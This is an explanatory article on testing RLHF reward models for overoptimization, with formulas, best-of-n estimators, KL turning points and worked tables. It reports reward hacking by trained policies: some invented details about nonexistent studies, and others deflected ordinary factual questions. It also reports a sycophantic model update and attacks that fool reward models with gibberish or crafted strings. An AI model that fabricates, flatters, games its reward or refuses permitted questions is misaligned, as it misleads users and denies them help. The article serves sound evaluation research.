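# Stress-testing learned reward models by optimizing against them in isolation

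## What is a reward model, and why attack it before training with it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how highly a person would rate that answer. Developers use these scores to train large language models, because a model that has only learned to predict the next word writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Nobody can write down helpfulness or tact as a rule for a computer to check, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. The reward model learns from a limited number of these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains on those scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

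The score is only an estimate of an answer's quality, though, and training searches for answers that raise it. The search tends to end up at answers whose scores are too high. Researchers can look for these answers in advance by optimizing against one reward model alone, at small scale, and checking how the quality of the answers changes.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that outputs one number, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They then fit it to human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

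$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r$ the score. Fitting means adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the choices that raters made. A score difference of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first answer to the second, a difference of 1 to a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 3 to a 95% chance. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Raw scores from different reward models therefore can't be compared until they are put on a common scale.

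Developers often skip this fitting and instead prompt a language model to judge the answer. They show it the question, the answer and perhaps a reference solution, and use its verdict as the reward. Below, "reward model" includes these judges.

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. The simplest way to optimize its answers is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers, raises the probability of those that score better than a second network predicted, and clips each update so that the policy changes gradually. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the second network's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides each answer's difference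 from that average by the group's standard deviation.

Researchers measure how far all this has moved the policy by its *KL distance*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This distance is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An unchanged policy is at 0. A policy that kept only outputs making up one tenth of its original probability, in the same proportions, would be at $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward. This *KL penalty* keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model has seen similar answers and its scores are more reliable.

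### Where score and quality part

The *proxy reward* is the score from the reward model under test, and it is the optimizer's objective. The *gold reward* is the test's stand-in for true quality, which the optimizer cannot access.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the terms "gold reward" and "proxy reward" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate thousands of answers at every stage of training costs too much, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimized a policy against a small model. The large model's score, the gold reward, rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score, the proxy reward, kept rising. That later stage is *overoptimization*, an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being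 a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only when more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, which excludes runs where quality merely stops improving.

A gold reward can be a larger reward model, a panel of stronger judges, human raters, or a program that checks a mathematical answer. None of these measures the truth perfectly, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent measure captures.

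An *exploit* is a poor answer, or a pattern of poor answers, that a reward model scores highly. Suppose a user asks what the 1987 Lindqvist study of sleep in lighthouse keepers found, and no such study exists. An assistant could reply, "I know of no such study; do you have a source for it?" It could also invent findings, writing under two headings that Lindqvist followed 412 keepers for six years and found they slept 50 minutes less in winter. A reward model that has learned to favour specific, well-organized answers, and cannot look anything up, may well score the invented findings higher.

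Something close to this happens in practice. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against reward models built on two open model families, Qwen and Llama, then asked the policies about some 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things. The Qwen-based reward model scored invented details about half a standard deviation or more above honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it made up details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama-based reward model mostly stopped answering. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

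### Testing in isolation

Full-scale training rarely relies on one reward. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on reward signals from a variety of sources, and their weighting shapes the result. A flaw in one reward model can have no visible effect during such training because another signal penalizes the same answers. When bad behavior does appear, nobody can immediately tell which signal produced it.

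In an isolated test, one reward model with frozen weights supplies the only reward, and a gold measure records quality without affecting training. For example, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a single judge as the only reward and no KL penalty, while a rule-based checker counted the correct answers. In a hand audit of 200 answers, the checker was right on 195.

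Freezing the reward model ensures that the test measures one fixed model, not one that its developers keep repairing during the run. The gold measure must stay hidden because it can't provide an independent check on training that it helps steer. When Wang and colleagues fed gold reward into some of their runs, they graded those runs with separate judges instead.

Whether to keep the KL penalty is more a matter of taste. Gao and colleagues also set it to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs, which shows what the policy can do under the reward model when no penalty restrains it. Wang and colleagues kept a small penalty, which is closer to the conditions of a production run.

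### Three meanings of exploitability

People who call a reward model exploitable can mean quite different things, and the differences affect which of two models they would choose.

One meaning is the gap between the optimizer's gains in proxy reward and gold reward at a given budget of samples or training steps. Gao and colleagues read this gap as a sign of how far the policy exploits the reward model. Wang and colleagues express it as a share of the proxy gain, and found that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain at the end of their runs had no matching gain in gold reward.

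Another is the *turning point*, the KL distance at which gold reward peaks. An early turning point means that even mild optimization does harm. In the runs just mentioned, gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. These runs barely had a turning point, even though about half of their apparent progress was not real.

The last is the highest score that a wrong answer can reach. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, search for strings of text that raise the score of faulty solutions, and they treat the score they can achieve as a direct measure of exploitability. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, and produced gibberish with an average score of 43.78. Answers by GPT-5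 to the same prompts averaged 17.48. However, a worst-case score doesn't measure how hard the worst case is to reach. They produced the gibberish by passing the attacking model's output through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary, and a policy that writes ordinary prose might never come near such strings.

Wahi illustrates the disagreement with a toy example. A policy can give five answers, and two reward models, A and B, score them on the same scale as the gold reward.

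| Answer | Probability at the start | Gold reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each model's largest error is overrating an answer by 0.9, but A overrates the rarest answer and B overrates the most common one. These figures give the following best-of-n results.

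| Measure | A | B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain without matching gold gain, best-of-4 | 0.03 | 0.40 | B |
| The same, best-of-1,000 | 0.91 | 0.46 | A |
| Turning point | 1.1 nats (best-of-8) | 0 nats | B |
| Highest score of an answer worth 0.1 or less | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |

With four samples, answer a turns up 94% of the time and B always selects it, so quality drops from the first step. Answer e turns up only 2% of the time with four samples, so A still mostly selects good answers and raises gold reward from 0.31 to 0.62. With a thousand samples, e turns up 99% of the time, and A selects it. By then B has less room to get worse, because its average score was already 0.44 too high before any optimization.

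So a developer who plans to pick the best of four answers should choose A, while one who plans to optimize hard has reason to worry most about A. Neither conclusion follows from the worst-case score alone. Real reward models can also resist one kind of optimization and fail under another. A Qwen model that grades mathematical reasoning withstood the text-string attack of Tiwari and colleagues, but under reinforcement learning it rewarded near-empty solutions that avoided errors by saying very little. From here on, *exploitability* means the gap for a stated optimizer and budget, not the turning point or the worst-case score.

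### Why test first

The plainest reason to attack a reward model before training with it is to find its flaws before other models learn them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors largely to one reward signal, which was meant to encourage a playful personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that signal tended to score answers containing the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to conversations where the playful personality was switched off. GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause. The goblins were harmless, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was less so. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.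 Testing the playful-personality signal alone would probably have revealed its preference for goblins, since the preference was visible in the signal's scores.

A developer may also need to choose among several candidate reward models. The usual measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that raters preferred. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and models of similar accuracy led to different outcomes. The Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models that led policies to fabricate and to deflect had the same held-out accuracy, 0.798.

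Attacking the reward model beforehand can also help decide when to stop training. During a real run, the proxy reward keeps rising even after the gold reward starts to fall, and the gold ratings that would reveal the decline are scarce (if they were plentiful, one would train on them directly). Measuring this turning point in advance suggests how much KL distance to allow, though it is unclear how well a figure from a small trial carries over to a large run.

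Developers often combine several reward models into an *ensemble*, hoping that if one member overrates an answer, the others will give it a low score. Averaging the scores does not remove *shared error*, the part of the scoring error that is common to all members. Whether tests of each member alone predict how the ensemble will fail depends on this shared error.

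## How does best-of-n sampling reveal overoptimization?

Best-of-n sampling is usually the first test worth running on a reward model because it involves no training. A tester samples n answers from the starting policy, selects the one the proxy scores highest, and checks against a gold measure whether the selected answers improve as n grows. Their average proxy reward always rises with n, since the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, but their gold reward may not.

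### One pool of answers for every n

For each prompt, the tester draws N answers, where N is at least the largest n of interest, and scores them all with both the proxy and the gold measure. The tester then works out, for each n up to N, the expected gold reward of the answer the proxy would select from n answers.

The obvious way to estimate the gold reward of best-of-n sampling is to draw n fresh answers, note the gold reward of the one the learned reward model scores highest, and repeat. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions using a web browser, calls this very wasteful. Each estimate uses n new answers, and answers drawn for one n are not reused for another. A hundred repetitions at n = 1,000 would take 100,000 answers to a single prompt.

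The paper's alternative is to average over every possible subset of n answers from the pool. Sort the pool by proxy reward, so that $S_1$ has the lowest score and $S_N$ the highest. Answer $S_i$ wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets. With $g$ for the gold reward, the estimate is

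$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g(S_i)$$

Each subset is a random sample of n answers, so the average is unbiased even though the subsets overlap. Once the pool is sorted, computing the whole curve from n = 1 to N takes only arithmetic.

Suppose a pool holds four answers with gold rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score. The formula gives an expected gold reward of 0.400 for n = 1, 0.467 for n = 2, 0.375 for n = 3 and 0.200 for n = 4. The expected reward rises at first because the worst answer has the lowest proxy score and the best answer has the second-highest. It then falls because the answer with the highest proxy score is poor.

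The top answer in the pool carries a weight of n/N. Near n = N, the estimate for a prompt therefore depends on one or two answers, so the tester needs either a pool several times larger than n or a great many prompts. Both options take a lot of computation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, went up to n = 1,024 on 500 mathematics problems, which took over 500,000 inferences for each reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about ten million answers per proxy. They reused those answers, with gold scores attached, from the data behind *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A pool with gold scores can be used to test any number of reward models, and each new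 model only has to score the existing answers.

### What to use as gold

The estimate is unbiased only with respect to the chosen gold measure, which has its own errors. Random errors do little harm because the proxy selects the answers independently of them, so they average out over prompts. Errors that the gold measure shares with the proxy are much worse. If both overrate long answers, the gold curve can keep rising while the answers get longer but no better.

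Researchers usually judge the proxy with a larger reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that this model should be much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that. In these experiments, the proxy learns from the larger model's preferences, so the larger model is correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how well the proxy's imitation holds up under optimization, but cannot show where the larger model departs from human judgment. For someone testing a finished reward model that learned from real human comparisons, a larger model provides only another estimate of human preferences.

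Another option is to train a second reward model on held-out human comparisons. *WebGPT* did this, and the second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. According to the paper, it is probably too optimistic at larger n, because selecting hard enough on one model also overoptimizes the other. Two models of the same design, trained on judgments from the same raters, will make many of the same mistakes, so the second model is less reliable at large n, where overoptimization is most likely.

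Mathematics and programming problems avoid most of this, since a program can check the answer. A correct final answer can still follow from faulty reasoning, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, suggest that results might look different if someone graded the proofs too. Researchers can also use checkable problems to test the other gold measures. Kim and colleagues measured the overoptimization of 14 reward models twice, once against a stronger reward model and once against the correctness of the answers. Their findings about which quicker tests predict overoptimization were similar either way. This gives some support for using a strong reward model as gold, at least in mathematics, but not much for doing so with tact or honesty, where no answer key exists.

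Human raters are closest to the real target, but estimating how often they prefer one set of answers to another, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,500 comparisons for each point on the curve. Raters can also be misled by the same confident fabrications that the reward model learned to favour from people like them. A reasonable compromise is to use a cheaper gold measure for the whole curve and human raters at a few values of n, including a large one.

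### How far does best-of-n move the policy?

To put a best-of-n curve on the same axis as a training run, one needs its KL distance. Suppose that every answer gets a different proxy score and that no single answer is at all likely. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. For answers from the starting policy, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL distance is the average logarithm of that density:

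$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages −1/n under best-of-n. The distance depends only on n, not on the reward model or the prompt.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Best-of-n sampling can move this policy at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from its start, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000. In Wahi's toy example above, which has five possible answers, best-of-8 with model A is 1.11 nats from the start, while the formula gives 1.20.

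The formula is nearly exact if the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice in a sample. Beirami and colleagues express this condition as $n^2\delta \ll 1$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 1,000, every answer's probability must be far below one in a million. Answers of several paragraphs usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no verdicts and short factual replies don't, so for those the tester should compute the distance from the answers' actual probabilities.

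Because the distance grows with the logarithm of n, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers. Gao and colleagues reached about 6 nats with 1,000 answers per prompt and needed 60,000 to reach 10. Getting to 20 nats would take more than a billion. Reinforcement learning reaches such distances with much less computation, since in their runs without a KL penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They also warn that the same distance in nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under different methods, so a best-of-n curve can't simply replace a training curve.

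### A toy case in which quality never falls

To see what a best-of-n curve looks like when the reward model's errors are pure noise, suppose each answer's gold reward and error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy reward is their sum.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
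| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.04 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

The gold reward is, on average, half of the proxy reward because the gold reward and the noise have equal variances here. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that selection raises the gold reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. If the noise had three times the variance of the gold reward, only a quarter of each gain in proxy reward would come from gold reward.

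The rewards grow slowly for the same reason the distance does. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and approaches it as n grows. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds only 0.73 to the gold reward.

By the definition used here, this reward model becomes more exploitable with every increase in n. Yet the gold score never starts to fall, so stopping early would not produce better answers. A gap between proxy and gold is therefore weak evidence that more optimization will do harm. Gao and colleagues' gold curves do fall, and they conclude that either the noise in their reward models has a different shape or something other than noise contributes to the decline.

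### What makes quality fall

One possible cause is that poor answers get more erratic scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the proxy scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and later falls towards zero. The wrong answers' top score catches up at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where the logarithm of $n^\star$ is half the square of the gap in means divided by the gap in spreads:

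$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, the crossover comes at about n = 7. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.2 at about 268,000. So a difference in spread that would be hard to notice in a few hundred scores separates a reward model that fails almost at once from one that never fails in practice. A crossover computed from rough estimates of the spreads deserves little trust when the best-of-n curve can be measured directly.

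This also helps explain why a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts so little. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, and a comparison test measures roughly how often that happens. At large n, the result depends only on the highest-scoring answers, and a comparison test contains few of them.

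Yano and colleagues tested these ideas on 10,000 answers per problem, for 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it. They scored the answers with six of the top-ranked reward models on RewardBench 2. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and in some settings accuracy did rise and then fall.

Rare but enormous errors in the reward model can also cause overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the error has a light tail, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare (as with the normal distribution), loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true quality. When the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no better than the starting policy. Similarly, in best-of-n, if errors are independent of quality but occasionally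 gigantic, the highest-scoring of many answers is the one with the largest error, so its quality is that of an answer picked at random. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so heavy tails may be more of a danger for future reward signals than an explanation of the declines seen so far.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to detect the risk of overoptimization from the proxy scores alone, without any gold measure. They estimate how heavy the upper tail of the scores is for each prompt, and select more cautiously where it is heavy. Yano and colleagues object that a heavy tail is harmless if it consists of correct answers. They seem right, since the scores alone don't show which answers are correct. But their own method of stopping early without gold labels has a similar weakness. It splits the scores into two groups and assumes that the group with the higher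 average is the correct one, which is a safe assumption only if the reward model already works fairly well.

In all of these cases, how the expected gold reward changes with n depends on the average gold reward at each percentile of the proxy score, because raising n only shifts weight towards the top percentiles. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. As n increased, the gold reward rose and then fell. If the faulty region is the top 5%, best-of-50 picks an answer from it 92% of the time.

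They also state a theorem that under best-of-n the gold reward changes direction at most once as n increases, for any gold reward that is bounded and never negative. The theorem can't hold that generally. A counterexample is a gold reward of 1 for answers between the 60th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and of 0 for all others. The expected gold reward rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 4, falls to 0.07 at n = 30, and is back up to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The result does hold if the average gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile increases. That is probably common, but a tester has to check it before concluding that there are no more peaks after the first.

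### Coverage by the starting policy

How much best-of-n can gain or lose also depends on what the starting policy tends to write. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with some better policy $\pi^\star$ that one would like to match, and define the *coverage coefficient*

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A low value means good coverage. If the starting policy is right once in a hundred attempts, and $\pi^\star$ gives the same correct answers and no wrong ones, then C is 100.

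Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's own answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. Once n is somewhat larger than C, the shortfall of best-of-n against $\pi^\star$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term reflects the risk that the sample contains no answer good enough to compete, and it shrinks as n grows. The second reflects the harm from overoptimization. Best-of-n can make any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers can't exceed $n\varepsilon^2$. With ε = 0.05, the chosen answers could be overrated by as much as 0.2 on average at n = 16, and by the full length of the scale at n = 400.

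These are worst cases, in which nearly all of the error sits on rare answers with top scores. In the Gaussian toy case, ε is 1 and the same reasoning allows a gap of about 32 at n = 1,000, but the actual gap is 2.29. However, Huang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large n there are reward models that do nearly as badly as the second term allows. A small average error on ordinary answers therefore does not guarantee a small gap, and only optimizing against the reward model shows where its errors lie.

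Reward models differ widely in how well they hold up under best-of-n sampling. In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the starting policy, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 8,192 for each grade-school mathematics problem. Selection by a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters left accuracy 5.6% below that of the starting policy, while selection by one with 7 billion raised it by 13.1%.

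Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is not the best way to use an imperfect reward model, even with an ideal n, and they propose a more cautious selection rule. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this depends on the measure. They use the *win rate*, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the starting policy, and find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. The two results are compatible because a rare answer with an extreme gold reward can move an average a long way but counts as only one win or loss. A tester who worries about occasional disasters should therefore plot the average gold reward as well as the win rate. Both papers conclude that too large an n does harm.

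### What the samples never contain

Best-of-n sampling can only select answers that the starting policy produces, so it can only reveal exploits that appear among the samples. An exploit that the policy produces once in a million answers has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, and it takes about 700,000 samples before it is more likely than not to appear. Until it appears, it doesn't affect the curve, however highly the reward model would score it.

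Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a search close to the initial policy. Reinforcement learning can move further away because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. If twelve successive updates each tripled the probability of that one-in-a-million exploit, it would make up about half of all answers. Best-of-n would need more than 500,000 samples per prompt to raise its probability as much. A training run must produce the exploit by chance once before it can reinforce it, but it samples many answers to many prompts, and a habit learned on one prompt can spread to others. A best-of-1,000 curve that never turns down is therefore good evidence about answers that the starting policy gives at least once in a few thousand attempts, but almost no evidence about rarer ones.

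## At what KL distance does real quality begin to fall?

The gap between proxy and gold reward usually opens as soon as optimization begins. Gold reward falls later, if at all, and in the pure-noise example above it never falls. An error in the reward model may cause neither problem. As Wahi points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount ranks answers exactly as the gold reward does, so optimizing against it does no harm.

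### Two formulas for gold reward

The best-known measurements of the turning point are still those Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer that a 6-billion-parameter gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the other 10,000. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each reward model, both by best-of-n sampling and by PPO. They expressed gold reward in standard deviations, with the starting policy's average at 0.

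Gold reward turned out to follow a simple curve when plotted against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The square root makes sense because KL distance grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the size of the change. The formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A higher $\alpha$ means that gold reward rises faster at first, and a higher $\beta$ means that the returns diminish sooner. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where it would have infinite slope. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but found that they fitted and extrapolated worse.

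Suppose that under best-of-n sampling $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, and that proxy reward rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$.

| KL distance (nats) | Answers per prompt | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 150 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 3.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |

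Gold reward peaks at a KL distance of 6.25 nats. By that point, more than half of the gain in proxy reward has no matching gain in gold reward.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the gold reward followed the predicted curve. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of their runs and compared it with the rest, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the whole runs when they chose the formula. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to $d$, but straight lines fit it badly, and they found no satisfactory formula for it.

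These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gold reward rose, fell and rose again as the number of sampled answers grew. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so its score for a single answer can be far from human judgment.

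### What moves the turning point

Larger reward models gave better results, and real quality began to fall at a larger KL distance. Under best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of $\alpha$ for all reward models, so only $\beta$ varied with size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons was much better.

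Policy size had surprisingly little effect on the turning point. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance and the gap was almost the same. If this held generally, a tester could measure the turning point on a small policy and apply it to a large one. But the result comes from only two policy sizes, and later work with other training methods, discussed below, suggests otherwise.

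The KL penalty didn't help either. It made a run settle at a shorter KL distance, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Calculating the peak

At the turning point the slope of the gold curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

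$$d^\star = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^\star = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^\star = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^\star = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^\star = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^\star = \beta d^\star$$

(One of the paper's captions gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height of the best-of-n peak, but that is its location.)

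With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, real quality under best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, as in the table above. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, real quality under reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, or 20.1 nats.

To save computation, a tester might fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the early part of a curve and calculate the peak from them. The next table shows what happens in these two examples if the tester gets $\alpha$ right but underestimates $\beta$, and optimizes up to the calculated peak.

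| Error in β | Best-of-n: stops at | Gold reward there | RL: stops at | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |
| 10% too low | 7.7 nats | 1.23 | 35 nats | 1.71 |
| 30% too low | 12.8 nats | 1.02 | 171 nats | −0.37 |

An error of 10% in $\beta$ moves the best-of-n turning point by 23% and the reinforcement learning one by 74%, because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential in the reinforcement learning formula. This error reduces gold reward only slightly, since both curves are flat near their peaks. But with an error of 30%, the reinforcement learning run ends with a worse policy than it started with.

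Errors of this size are easy to make before the peak. At 1 nat, $\log d$ is zero, so the gold reward in the reinforcement learning formula equals $\alpha$ whatever $\beta$ is. At 4 nats, lowering $\beta$ by 10% changes the gold reward by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to detect with a few hundred human ratings.

The formula is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts on summaries as the gold measure and found the same rise and fall. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-n formula. The choice of formula greatly affects where the peak falls.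 A quadratic that agrees with the reinforcement learning example at 4 and 16 nats differs from it by at most 0.07 standard deviations in between, yet peaks at 13 nats instead of 20.

So measuring past the peak is better than calculating where it should be. If that isn't practical, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late, because at half the KL distance of the peak, gold reward has already made 91% of its gain in the best-of-n formula and 95% in the other.

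Khalaf and colleagues give a condition for the best-of-n peak that doesn't require fitting a curve. In rearranged form, the condition is that gold reward has zero covariance with the logarithm of the proxy percentile among the answers best-of-n selects. Before the peak, selected answers with higher proxy scores tend to be better, and after it they tend to be worse. A tester with gold scores for a pool of answers can calculate this covariance for each n and see how fast it is shrinking, though, as shown earlier, there may be more than one peak.

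Turning points can come early even with large reward models. *APLOT* (2025) proposes a new way to train reward models and compares it with existing methods in best-of-n tests on 300 prompts, using 8-billion-parameter proxies and a 27-billion-parameter gold model. Under several existing methods, gold reward stopped rising or fell beyond 2 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 19 answers per prompt. Under the new method, it kept rising throughout the tested range.

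### Why quality lags and then falls

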